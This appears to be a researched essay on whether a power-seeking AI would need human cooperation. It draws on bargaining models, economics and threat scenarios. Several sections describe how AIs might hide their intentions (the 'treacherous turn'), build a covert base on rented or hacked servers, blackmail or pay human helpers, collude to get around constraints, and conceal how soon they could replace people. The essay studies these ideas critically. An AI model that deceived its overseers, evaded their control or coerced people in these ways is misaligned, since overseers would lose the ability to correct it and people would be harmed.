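# Would an AI Seeking Power Need Human Cooperation?

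## What it means for an AI to need people, or for people to need it

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether an AI seeking power would need people's help, and about how much people would gain from being needed. The argument starts from the claim that an agent more intelligent than the people around it can pay some of them, persuade others and keep the rest from acting together. Once machines can do the work, it can do without them all. On this view, intelligence is the most efficient weapon because anyone with enough of it can get others to provide labor, money and official approval.

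Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they say an AI on a company's servers could get outside help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or just asking. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison.

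Some critics argue that an AI that depends on people has to bargain with them and therefore leave them something. Others argue that people can refuse to serve it, as subjects have sometimes refused to serve rulers.

### Two meanings of "necessary"

Both sides discuss whether cooperation is necessary, but this can mean two things. The AI may need human cooperation to reach its goals, or people may come to need to cooperate with the AI because anyone who refuses alone ends up worse off. If one of these is true, we can infer little about whether the other is.

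Suppose a restaurant owner who can barely cook employs ten cooks and would have almost no dinners to sell without them. In this invented example, a cook who stays and accepts poor terms gets 10. If all ten walk out, the owner gives in and each gets 14, but a cook who walks out alone is replaced and gets 4. The cooks may all know that they would do better by leaving together, yet each stays because none can count on the other nine to leave. The owner needs the cooks as a group but can keep the terms poor because each cook, acting alone, needs the owner. If machines could do the cooking, the owner would no longer need the cooks, though they might still need the owner if the restaurant were the only place in town to eat.

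People who expect humans to keep some power over AI usually argue that AI will need people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who wrote that where AI complements people, they "remain indispensable for value creation and retain bargaining power". This reasoning may have a gap, because a restaurant's ten cooks can be indispensable together while any one of them is easy to replace.

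### The vocabulary of the bargain

*Leverage* is the ability to withhold something the other side needs, or to harm that side. A restaurant cook, for example, can refuse to work on a Saturday night or tell regular customers about unsavory ingredients in the soup. In Mohseni's game-theoretic model, human leverage over an AI has the same two sources. Withholding loses its force when the AI stops needing what people supply, and the threat of harm loses its force when the AI's output grows much faster than the damage people can do to it.

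The *disagreement point* is what each side ends up with if they reach no agreement. For the owner that is a nearly empty dining room, and for the cook it is some savings and a job search. This is easy to confuse with what each side had before they met, and Mohseni's whole argument depends on the distinction. If the owner can blacklist a cook with every kitchen in town, a cook who refuses an offer ends up poorer than before taking the job, so a bad offer is worth accepting as long as it is better than being blacklisted. Even when there is no open conflict and both sides sign willingly, the weaker side can end up worse off than if the stronger had never arrived.

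*Independence*, which Mohseni writes as θ, is the share of its full output that an AI could produce without human help, from 0 to 1. A restaurant owner who could serve 20 of the usual 100 dinners alone has an independence of 0.2. An AI that dropped people would lose the remaining share, 1 − θ, which is 80 dinners in the restaurant example. If the owner cares nothing for the cooks, and they cannot hurt the owner in any other way, the owner would never pay more to keep them than those 80 dinners are worth.

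*Self-sufficient AI* is AI that controls enough machinery to maintain and extend itself without human work. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, proposed a test for it in January 2026 in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. AIs pass if they could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. A kitchen of cooking robots that needs a human repairman fails. To pass, the robots would also have to repair each other, build their own replacements and keep the power station running. An AI can pass with an independence below 1, because an AI that could survive without people might still produce more with them.

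A *chokepoint* is a needed input that can come from only one supplier, or from suppliers who act as one. A town's only fishmonger can set the price of fish, but competition among five fishmongers would prevent that, however badly the restaurant needs fish. Mohseni derives the same result for people who supply an AI. If the AI can buy the input from any of several identical groups, each group gets only its disagreement point, which is what it would have without a deal. As with the ten cooks, people benefit from being needed only when nobody can undercut them.

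That gives the stronger side a reason to keep the others apart. *Divide and rule* means keeping control of several groups by giving each a reason not to act with the others, as when the restaurant owner promises the pastry cook a raise for staying out of a complaint. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, modeled such conflicts after seeing people who worry about AI's present harms quarrel with people who worry about its future ones. They use the model to explain why groups under a common threat have gained by uniting, and why whoever threatens them has gained by splitting them. The owner fears *collective refusal*, in which enough people withhold work or obedience together to stop whoever depends on them, as ten cooks would by walking out at six on a Saturday.

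### The people in between

A *human intermediary* is a person who, knowingly or not, does something for an AI that it cannot do itself. We can distinguish four kinds by why the person helps.

The hired do it for pay, like a courier who will carry a box for any client.

Some people help an AI because they have been persuaded to want to. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the users who demanded the return of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI had withdrawn partly to replace it with one that flattered people less. The size of the protest surprised researchers at the company, and the model had not tried to organise it. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* invites readers to imagine an AI that did try to organise its supporters. That is a fair question, but complaining online takes very little effort, and the episode doesn't show how many of those users would have taken a risk or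 done a month's work for the model.

Coerced people help an AI because it threatens them. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes how AIs could use blackmail and other threats to win the cooperation of key people, such as political leaders or the heads of AI companies. The AIs could also make sincere promises, roughly that they will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better when they do. Such a promise falls somewhere between a wage and persuasion.

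Some people may help an AI without knowing whose plan they are serving. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a language model that, without trying to, caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. In the Cold Takes essay, unwitting people help manufacture robots with hidden back doors that AIs could later use to take control.

One person can belong to several of these kinds. A courier who doesn't know that the client is an AI, for example, is both hired and unknowing. The distinction matters because people of each kind stop helping for different reasons. Hired people may leave for a better offer, and persuaded people may change their minds after an argument or a disappointment. Coerced people need protection before they can stop. Unknowing people need only find out that they are working for an AI, but until they do, they can't decide to stop working for it, which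 is a problem for anyone relying on people to refuse.

### Why an AI would seek power

All this assumes that the AI seeks power. The usual reason for expecting it to is that more resources make most goals easier to reach. An AI set to prove theorems can use more computers, one set to cure diseases can use more laboratories, and either will get less done if someone switches it off. Mohseni relies on this premise for almost any open-ended goal and credits it to earlier work by Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Alexander Turner, among others. The restriction to open-ended goals matters because an assistant with five minutes to fetch a coffee gains nothing from a plan that takes a year. Mohseni uses an AI's "goals" as a summary of what the system reliably does, which need not imply anything about an inner life. The debate about human cooperation mostly takes the premise for granted. The Cold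 Takes essay sets motive aside and covers only what would happen if AIs did try to overthrow humanity.

These writers worry about a *misaligned AI*, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. A minor example would be a restaurant booking program that is set to keep every table full and sells each table twice. They fear that a misaligned AI could lead to *takeover*, in which an AI or a group of AIs gains lasting control that people cannot reverse. A restaurant manager would have this kind of control if they held the deed and the keys and were friends with the local judge, but not if they had only bullied the owner for a year.

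AIs could take over before they are self-sufficient. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, finds it plausible that AIs could firmly control the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. In a conversation with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she described people doing unskilled labour with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which an AI directs them. Lee thought such a society would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, and hoped that people would not put up with it. The AI in that scenario would need human work every day, but this would help the workers only if they could take advantage of it.

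### What agents can do in late 2026

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. METR measures agents by their time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take a human expert. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take the expert two hours, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the strongest models could finish tasks, mostly in software, that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would multiply the length roughly tenfold in a year. Agents also run errands. OpenAI's Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI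 ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, and since December 2 they have come with a $20-a-month subscription. They will soon have their own email addresses, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). An agent with an email address and a means of payment has most of what a client needs to hire a stranger online.

People still have some control. American users approve a Dot's purchases through a payment feature called ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user agrees. These approval steps are product rules that a company can change.

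Other work stays with people because agents do it badly. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, which involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried models on its own daily work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Newer models also fell short. Hong (2026) tested six in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Epoch's tests cover only one small office, but they are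 closer to a real job than most benchmarks.

An AI may also need people for physical work. Cotra and Lee discuss mining, logging, fibre-optic cables on telephone poles and in crawl spaces, and the machines in Taiwanese chip factories whose quirks a few thousand specialists know from experience. Lee says that for many such tasks, a robot might do 99% of the work and still need a person on site for the rest.

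### Four links and four replies

The claim that intelligence is enough depends on four steps. First, an AI with money can hire people for whatever it cannot do, though sceptics reply that people who control something it cannot get elsewhere can set terms or decline. Second, it can persuade people to help for nothing, but sceptics doubt that someone who enjoys a model's company will take real risks on its behalf. Third, it can divide those who might resist, to which the long-standing reply is that people under a common threat do better by joining forces. Finally, it can replace everyone with machines, but Lee expects this to take decades, long enough for the people still working to use the leverage their work gives them.

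## The case that greater intelligence can turn people into instruments

In an essay on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone even if they could do only roughly what a skilled person can do from a computer at home. He supposes that for some reason they act together against humanity. Most other accounts of how an AI could overpower people assume that it is far cleverer than any person.

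### Winning by numbers

The argument starts with copying. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI will already have the hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky estimates how many by adapting a report by Ajeya Cotra. If training takes 10^30 operations and one copy uses 10^14 operations a second, the computing power used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run 300 million copies for one year. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

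The result depends almost entirely on the ratio between the two costs. If each copy cost a hundred times as much to run, there would be only 3 million copies, about the population of a large city. Karnofsky presents the figures as a simplified example, which assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036.

Each copy has the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a software engineer or a quantitative trader, so the copies can then earn money and spend it on more hardware. They can also research how to run more copies on the hardware they have. A larger population earns more and does more research, so it could soon reach billions. The argument relies on the population growing quickly and doesn't require any single copy to think faster than a person. Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation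 over the internet. We would worry about those people even though they could not touch anything on Earth.

### A base of their own

Karnofsky accepts that the AIs would be vulnerable if they showed their intentions too early, because people could attack or switch off the few places where most of the servers are. So in his account they behave well for a long time and wait until acting together would succeed, as people who hate their government mostly avoid hopeless uprisings. Meanwhile, companies run more and more of them because it is profitable. He expects some warning signs, but he points out that in civil wars people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly.

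While they wait, the AIs need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. They could recruit human allies, give them valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and ask them to rent servers and buy land. The property would officially belong to people, so the authorities would have trouble noticing anything wrong. AIs could also exploit security holes at the company that runs them and use its servers as their base, while appearing to staff to be working hard on the company's business. If armed forces already relied on AI to operate much of their equipment, AIs might be able to defend some territory themselves or make a deal with a government.

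The base then grows through its earnings and attracts more allies. Eventually governments hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today. People may know that the AIs there want autonomy and have done some bad things, but not realise how large the threat is. When the base is strong enough, AIs elsewhere join in. People can shut those AIs down, but then they lose much of the use of their own servers and robots just when they need them.

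Running only a few human-level AIs might not prevent this. Karnofsky borrows a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, who described such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Plenty of computing power would be for sale. A single AI that broke into enough servers to copy itself could find a few allies and start making money, and from outside this might look like some people running a trading firm.

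Karnofsky assumes that the AIs act together, which lets him dismiss the hope that AIs belonging to many companies and governments would keep each other in check. If half of the 300 million copies stayed loyal to their users, his calculation would come out very differently. There is some evidence that copies of one model can cooperate. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told The Great Simplification (2026) about an incident involving OpenAI in which thousands of agents worked together for four months to get around their constraints, without reporting it to the people in charge. Yampolskiy thinks this comes easily to copies because each can treat the others as itself. That reasoning doesn't apply to AIs trained separately by rival companies.

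### Getting things done without hands

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* that an AI with internet access can do anything a remote worker or a hacker can do, and can get people or robots to do the rest. They think software limits today's robots more than hardware does, so a clever enough AI could do much more with existing robots. It might take control of them by hacking or by fooling someone, or a company might put it in charge. They also think a superintelligence might not need robots, and that a couple of human assistants with access to a laboratory might be enough.

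Their comparison of such an AI to an imprisoned crime boss works up to a point. Neither can act in person in the outside world, so both have to work through messages. But a crime boss usually arrives in prison with an organisation whose members know what happens to people who disobey. A new AI would have to build such an organisation.

Yampolskiy told Gizmodo in 2021 that a superintelligence could make money by trading stocks, playing poker or writing, and use the profits to pay people to do its bidding. Cryptocurrency would let it do this "secretly and at scale", because opening a wallet doesn't require identification. The AI could also buy computing power and recruit what Yampolskiy called an "army of human workers". Secrecy may be harder than he suggests, since most cryptocurrencies keep a public record of every payment, and paying that many workers would create many records. Still, people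 already make a living from trading, poker and writing, so an AI would not have to invent a new way to earn money.

### Bostrom on manipulation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had treated the subject several years earlier in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the book's sixth chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which the AI could use to escape human control, win support and encourage people to do what it wants. Another is economic productivity, which would pay for the rest. The others are hacking, strategy, technology research and the ability to make itself more intelligent. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of everyone else in the world. An AI need not start with all six, since one that was very good at AI research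 could give itself social skills.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) also explains why people might help such an AI without suspecting its plans. An AI that is still too weak to win has a reason to hide those plans until nobody can resist. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops hiding them a "treacherous turn". Until then, the AI would seem to be on the side of the people helping it.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a text diagram of the book's main argument, reduces all of this to one premise that assumes a lot: a superintelligence in its early stages has the means to "bring any resources on earth, including humans, under its control". Together with premises about the AI's goals, this leads to the conclusion that the AI would probably reduce humans to "mere means".

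### The argument in four premises

Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Soares, Yampolskiy and Bostrom differ about how intelligent the AI has to be, but we can combine their arguments into one.

1. A capable enough AI can get money, and insight into what people want and fear.
2. With money and insight, it can get people to help it.
3. Through its helpers, it can get physical and institutional reach, meaning control of buildings and machines as well as influence over official decisions.
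4. With enough reach, it can build machines that replace its helpers.

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, counts money as a form of power because it is useful for almost any plan. The first premise would be false if intelligence earned much less than these writers expect, for example because millions of identical traders would compete for the same profits. One commenter on *Superintelligence 8* predicted that the world would close its stock markets before it let a single trader dominate them. The same guide quotes a broader objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence has to bring a large gain in power. Bostrom thinks a supercomputer would be to us as we are to a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant to a mouse, since elephants do not run the affairs of mice. But an AI would start with an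 advantage that elephants lack, because people owe much of their power to knowledge that earlier generations wrote down, and AI models learn from a great deal of that writing before they do anything else.

The second premise would be false if the people an AI needed refused to help, or if others caught and stopped those who did. It can be true for some kinds of help and false for others, since someone who would carry a box for a stranger might refuse to hand over the keys to a power station. Money would also be of little use if everyone who received an odd offer reported it.

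Even an AI with many helpers might not get far if they lacked the authority to make important decisions. Ten thousand couriers, for example, could not approve a new power line. The third premise would be false if important decisions always needed the agreement of several people who checked each other's work, and if the AI could not win over enough of them. Threatening political leaders or company heads, as Karnofsky suggests, would be a shortcut, but these people can call the police and usually have bodyguards.

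The fourth premise, about self-sufficient AI, would be false if machines remained unable to do some necessary work or if people stopped helping before the machines were ready. Lee expects the machines to take decades, but the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, thinks superintelligent systems would put their resources into robotics and create a robot economy within months. An AI's human helpers could strike before it replaced them, but a strike after that would achieve very little. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes the same danger from human plotters, who might be able to ignore strikes and civil disobedience if AI did the work.

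An argument with four premises is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each had an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41%. But this argument is only one route to the conclusion. An AI that hid on a company's own servers could get a base without any helpers, and one that took control of robots could act physically without recruiting people. Someone who shows that people won't work for an AI has ruled out the main route but still has to address the others.

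### How many people would have to help?

An AI could recruit human helpers without mind control. Suppose it needs 1,000 helpers and can contact 10 million people online. It succeeds if one person in 10,000 agrees, however sensible and loyal the rest are. These figures are invented, but they show why it isn't much comfort that most people would refuse. Spammers also rely on a small fraction of recipients responding.

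The AI has also told millions of people about its offer, and some of them will talk. It therefore has a strong reason to make the work look ordinary, so that those who refuse have nothing to report and those who accept don't know whom they are working for. Recruiting is also harder when the AI needs particular people. If one in 10,000 of Taiwan's few thousand chip-machine specialists were willing to help, the AI would probably get nobody.

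An AI might not need to recruit the people who build its hardware. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* points out that many people already build server farms, expand chip production and mine rare earths, and asks why a superintelligence would want to get rid of them. Nobody had to trick or threaten these people, because they work for wages and their employers expect to profit. But this also means that the AI doesn't control them. If the companies ran out of money or a government stopped the building, most of them would do something else.

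### Where the argument needs superintelligence

Much of the argument requires only ordinary ability. An AI no cleverer than a competent freelancer could earn some money, rent a server and hire someone for a routine job. Defeating humanity would take more. Karnofsky's argument relies on huge numbers of AIs that cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario needs very few helpers, but the AI has to be clever enough to know what a couple of laboratory assistants should do. Kokotajlo's robot economy depends on superintelligence. Superintelligence would also help an AI hide from investigators who have capable AIs of their own.

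Yampolskiy relies most on the argument from greater intelligence. He told The Great Simplification that people have never been able to make each other safe, since any employee might steal data and any spouse might cheat. A group can still control one person because everybody has about the same power and intelligence, but he thinks a group couldn't control something a million times smarter. The argument doesn't apply to the AIs in Karnofsky's essay, which are individually no smarter than we are. A group of people could control any one of them, and the danger comes from there being 300 million.

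In 2021 Yampolskiy thought we might predict some of a superintelligence's harmful actions by asking what a smart human would do, and this led him to poker and cryptocurrency. When Triggernometry (2026) asked how AI would destroy humanity, he compared us to squirrels, which don't know that guns or traps exist and so could never guess how people might kill them. The comparison protects his conclusion from objections to any particular premise. If it turned out that nobody would work for an AI at any price, he could reply that a superintelligence would find some other way. But then no discovery about how people respond to offers, threats or flattery could count for or against his conclusion, whereas the four premises can be at least partly tested.

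## The case that an AI that needs people must bargain with them

An AI that relies on people to do its work has a reason to keep them alive and productive as long as it can't replace them. Some economists and legal scholars think this would restrain even an AI that cared nothing for human welfare. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) analyzes such an AI using economic research on bandits, kings and other rulers far stronger than their subjects.

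Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, imagines a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It needs zinc, which people own, so it has to buy or steal it. Thompson works out what the AI would do in four situations, each worse for people than the one before.

### From trade to tribute

In the mildest situation, a human government can still punish the AI, for example by fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. The AI gains more by stealing than by buying if nobody responds, and less if somebody does, so it buys its zinc as long as it expects to be punished for stealing. But people will punish a powerful AI only if the theft would hurt them more than carrying out the punishment would. Thompson accepts that people might put up with some small thefts, as societies put up with some crime. However, his game has only one round, so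 it doesn't model a long series of small thefts, which could add up to a great deal.

Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong rivals elsewhere. Each AI can steal freely in its own territory, but people can move. If an AI takes everything, some of them leave and produce zinc for a rival instead. It does better by taking little enough that people stay, which Thompson calls skimming. He calls the result a "market for theft". It works only if some rival would take less and the AIs don't collude. It also protects some people better than others, since software engineers can move their work more easily than zinc miners can.

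If one AI defeats the rest, people can't leave it for another. Thompson's reason for hope in this case comes from *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, in which Olson (1993) wondered why people in 1920s China might prefer a warlord who robbed them continually to bandits who robbed them once and left. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily but drove out other thieves, including the army of a bandit called White Wolf. A roving bandit takes everything, so his victims have little reason to produce more. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out does better by taking a share each year, because his subjects keep the rest and so go on working.

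Olson called such a ruler's stake in everybody else's output an "encompassing interest". This interest can lead him to spend money on his subjects. If he collects a third of any increase in the country's income, he gains from a $1 million road that raises this income by more than $3 million. Thompson's lone AI is in the same position. It never buys zinc, since taxing people is cheaper and they can't stop it, but it may leave them enough to keep producing.

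### When taxing pays more than seizing

Thompson compares two plans. The AI can seize everything now, gaining S, and then collect a much smaller amount, s, in each later period, because people who have lost everything produce less. Or it can collect a moderate tax, T, in every period forever. The AI's discount factor, δ, measures its patience. If δ is 0.8, a ton of zinc next period is worth as much to the AI as 0.8 tons now.

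Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and seizing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the condition for taxing:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

We can read this as the AI deciding whether to delay a seizure by one period. If it waits, it gives up S − T now but can seize S next period, when it would otherwise have collected only s.

Suppose that an AI can either tax people, which yields 40 a period, or seize everything they have, which yields 100 at once but only 10 in each later period because they have lost everything. The AI does at least as well by taxing if its discount factor is two-thirds or more. At a discount factor of 0.8, taxing forever is worth 200 and seizing is worth 140, while at 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and seizing is worth 110.

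Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. But an AI that could live forever might still expect a rival or its own developers to replace it next year. Thompson also suggests that the AI might commit itself to a fixed tax rate, or to a fair hearing before it takes anything, so that people would feel safe enough to produce more. But Olson, Thompson's own source, points out that nobody can enforce an autocrat's promises, because a ruler whom a judge could hold to his promises wouldn't be an autocrat.

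### If the AI needs people only for a while

The comparison between taxing and seizing assumes that human output stays valuable to the AI for ever, whereas Mohseni's bargaining model centres on the case in which the AI's need for people ends. Thompson doesn't work out this case, but we can with the same numbers and a discount factor of 0.8. Suppose the AI needs people for only two periods, after which machines do everything.

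| Plan | First period | Second period | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, then seize | 40 | 100 | 40 + 0.8 × 100 = 120 |
| Seize at once | 100 | 10 | 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 108 |
| Tax twice | 40 | 40 | 40 + 0.8 × 40 = 72 |

The AI does best by taxing until the final period and then taking everything, although it is patient enough to tax forever in Thompson's version. In each period before the last, it faces the same choice about whether to wait one more, and it waits if its discount factor is above 0.67. Its dependence on people therefore delays the seizure but does not prevent it, and adding more periods only makes the delay longer.

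Olson saw the same problem with human rulers. A king who cares only about the next year gains by confiscating anything worth more than the tax he could collect on it that year. Olson suggests that subjects therefore had good reason to mean it when they cried "long live the king". With an AI, how long it survived would matter less than how long it had a use for people. Thompson concludes that people suffer the worst outcome only if the AI is impatient and they can neither punish it nor leave. But in the two-period case, the AI takes everything even though it is patient.

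If people saw the seizure coming, they would have no reason to produce a surplus for the second period, so the AI might find only about 10 left to seize. Waiting would then be worth 48 instead of 120, less than the 108 the AI would get by seizing everything immediately. The AI would therefore gain by hiding how soon it could replace people.

Thompson's only discussion of an AI that needs nothing from people is a brief one in his conclusion. He thinks such an AI would have little reason to steal but might still harm people through side effects such as pollution, and that people might then pay it to stop. But it is unclear what they could pay with. If the AI would accept a payment, people still have something it can use, which an AI that strong could probably just take.

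### Goods that nobody has made yet

In Thompson's bleakest situation, the AI gets a single chance to take from people, so it has no reason to leave anything for later. People may still have a way out, because the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. If they produce only enough for their own use, an AI that needs more has to pay them first and wait for delivery. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

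Suppose a trade with people is worth E to the AI, and ignoring them and using its resources elsewhere is worth I. The AI pays in advance if its discount factor is at least I/E. If E is 50 and I is 40, that threshold is 0.8. As machines improve, the AI's alternatives improve too, and once I is as large as E, the AI won't pay in advance however patient it is.

Thompson also treats humanity as a single seller. With many sellers, the AI could pay whoever asked for least, as the restaurant owner can with cooks who don't act together. An AI can't steal zinc that is still in the ground, but it might threaten people until they dug it up, and Thompson's payment game doesn't include threats. He treats slavery as another version of the lone ruler, and expects a patient owner to provide food, healthcare and education if these raise output enough. People would survive under such an owner, even though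 the AI had taken over completely.

### Why a superintelligence might use human work at all

Thompson argues that an AI could have a use for human miners even if it were better than them at mining zinc. His reason is comparative advantage, an idea that economists first used to explain trade between countries. A worker has a comparative advantage in a job if the work they give up to do it is worth less than the work another worker would have to give up. So even someone who is worse at everything has a comparative advantage in something.

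The economics writer Noah Smith applies comparative advantage to AI in his Noahpinion essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published in March 2024 and reposted with clarifications two years later. In his example, an hour of an AI doctor's care is worth $1,000 and an hour of a human doctor's care is worth $200. The computing power that runs the AI doctor for that hour could instead produce $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the person sees the patient, the total is $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, the person would have to do $1,200 worth of engineering in an hour to match that. So it makes sense to employ the human doctor, even though the AI is five times better at the job.

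The argument requires a shortage of something that AI uses and people don't, and Smith thinks computing power is one such thing. Some readers reply that computing power will become very cheap. Smith answers that a society with more AI would also be richer and would find more valuable things for the AI to do, so using it for a job that people could do would mean giving up even more valuable work.

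Even if Smith is right that people would still have work, it might not pay enough to live on. If an hour of human work saves an AI one hour on a chip, the AI would pay no more for it than the chip-hour is worth. That might be $20 if demand for chips grows faster than supply, or ten cents if supply grows faster. In a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could do the same work, and workers' share of total income approaches zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) modifies this model by assuming that physical work takes far more computing power than office work. People might then keep physical jobs, and some share of income, for a long time.

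Smith never claimed that good wages were certain, and he cites a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which pay falls suddenly once machines can do every task. The work that remains may also suit only some people. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which people who are good at producing things outnumber those who are good at coordinating others ten to one. As AI improves, the coordinators move into teams of AIs and the rest lose their jobs, and even the coordinators' wages fall. The jobs left to people in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) include checking AIs' work and setting their goals, but the paper describes even these as precarious in the long run.

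Smith also grants an exception that could undo the argument. People don't run on computer chips, but both they and AI need energy and land. Horses were still good at pulling things when cars arrived, but their numbers collapsed because the city land and human effort used to keep them had become more valuable for other purposes. Smith admits that if making more computing power took only more energy, it could be profitable to starve people in order to run more AI.

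Suppose that keeping a worker fed, housed and warm takes 50 kilowatt-hours a day, and a robot can do the same work with 10. An AI short of energy would save 40 kilowatt-hours a day for each worker it replaced. An AI with plenty of energy but too few chips might keep the worker, because running the robot would use chips it needed for something else.

Smith doubts that energy will be the main limit. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something else must be making chips expensive. He also expects governments to step in before people starve, and the repost presents his argument partly as a case for limiting the land and energy that data centres can use. This policy is sensible if people own AI, as Smith assumes, but an AI that is trying to take over could try to evade the law or get it repealed. The policy would then work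 only if people could enforce it, as in Thompson's mildest situation.

### Making trade worth more than conflict

Comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people, but the AI may have no safe way to trade. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AIs are now property. A company that finds its AI has the wrong goals can switch it off or retrain it, and the police will side with the company. The AI can't keep what it earns or hold anyone to a promise, so it has little to lose by fighting.

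Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, describe this as a game between people and AIs. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each.

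A treaty against attacking wouldn't solve the problem, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to hear the case. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals, and courts can enforce a deal of that size. In their example, each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

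That number does not include discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but no number would be enough for a sufficiently impatient AI. An endless series of trades worth 3 each has a value of 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.9994. An AI that trades every day only has to value next year at about 80% of this year to meet that requirement, but one that trades once a year would have to be extraordinarily patient. The payoffs are only illustrative, but they suggest that trade would have to be frequent or very valuable to compete with an attack.

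The trading also can't have a known end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would do better to attack than to complete it. Expecting that, each would want to attack one trade earlier, and the same reasoning leads back to the first trade. In the two-period example, the AI could safely wait because people couldn't strike first. Here either side can, so a known end could make the conflict start sooner.

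Salib and Goldstein support their case with evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less violence between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These are good reasons to think that trade can calm conflicts between people, but Hindus and Muslims had no reason to expect that one group would soon be able to do without the other.

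The destruction caused by fighting gives both sides another reason to make a deal. If a war would destroy 20% of everything and each side had an even chance of winning, each would end up with 40% on average. Both would then prefer any peaceful split that gave each of them more than 40%. Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could make an attack harm the AI more, for example by building a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Losing those chips might hurt people much less than it hurt the AI.

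### How far the proposal reaches

Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AIs of moderate power, which are dangerous but could still lose a war. An AI that was certain to win with almost no losses would have no reason to fear attacking, and if it also had no shortage of computing power or anything else, it wouldn't benefit from trade. If the first AIs to be considered for rights are that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." They think only an extremely powerful AI would reach this point, but they accept Smith's exception, so a shortage of energy could end the gains from trade much sooner.

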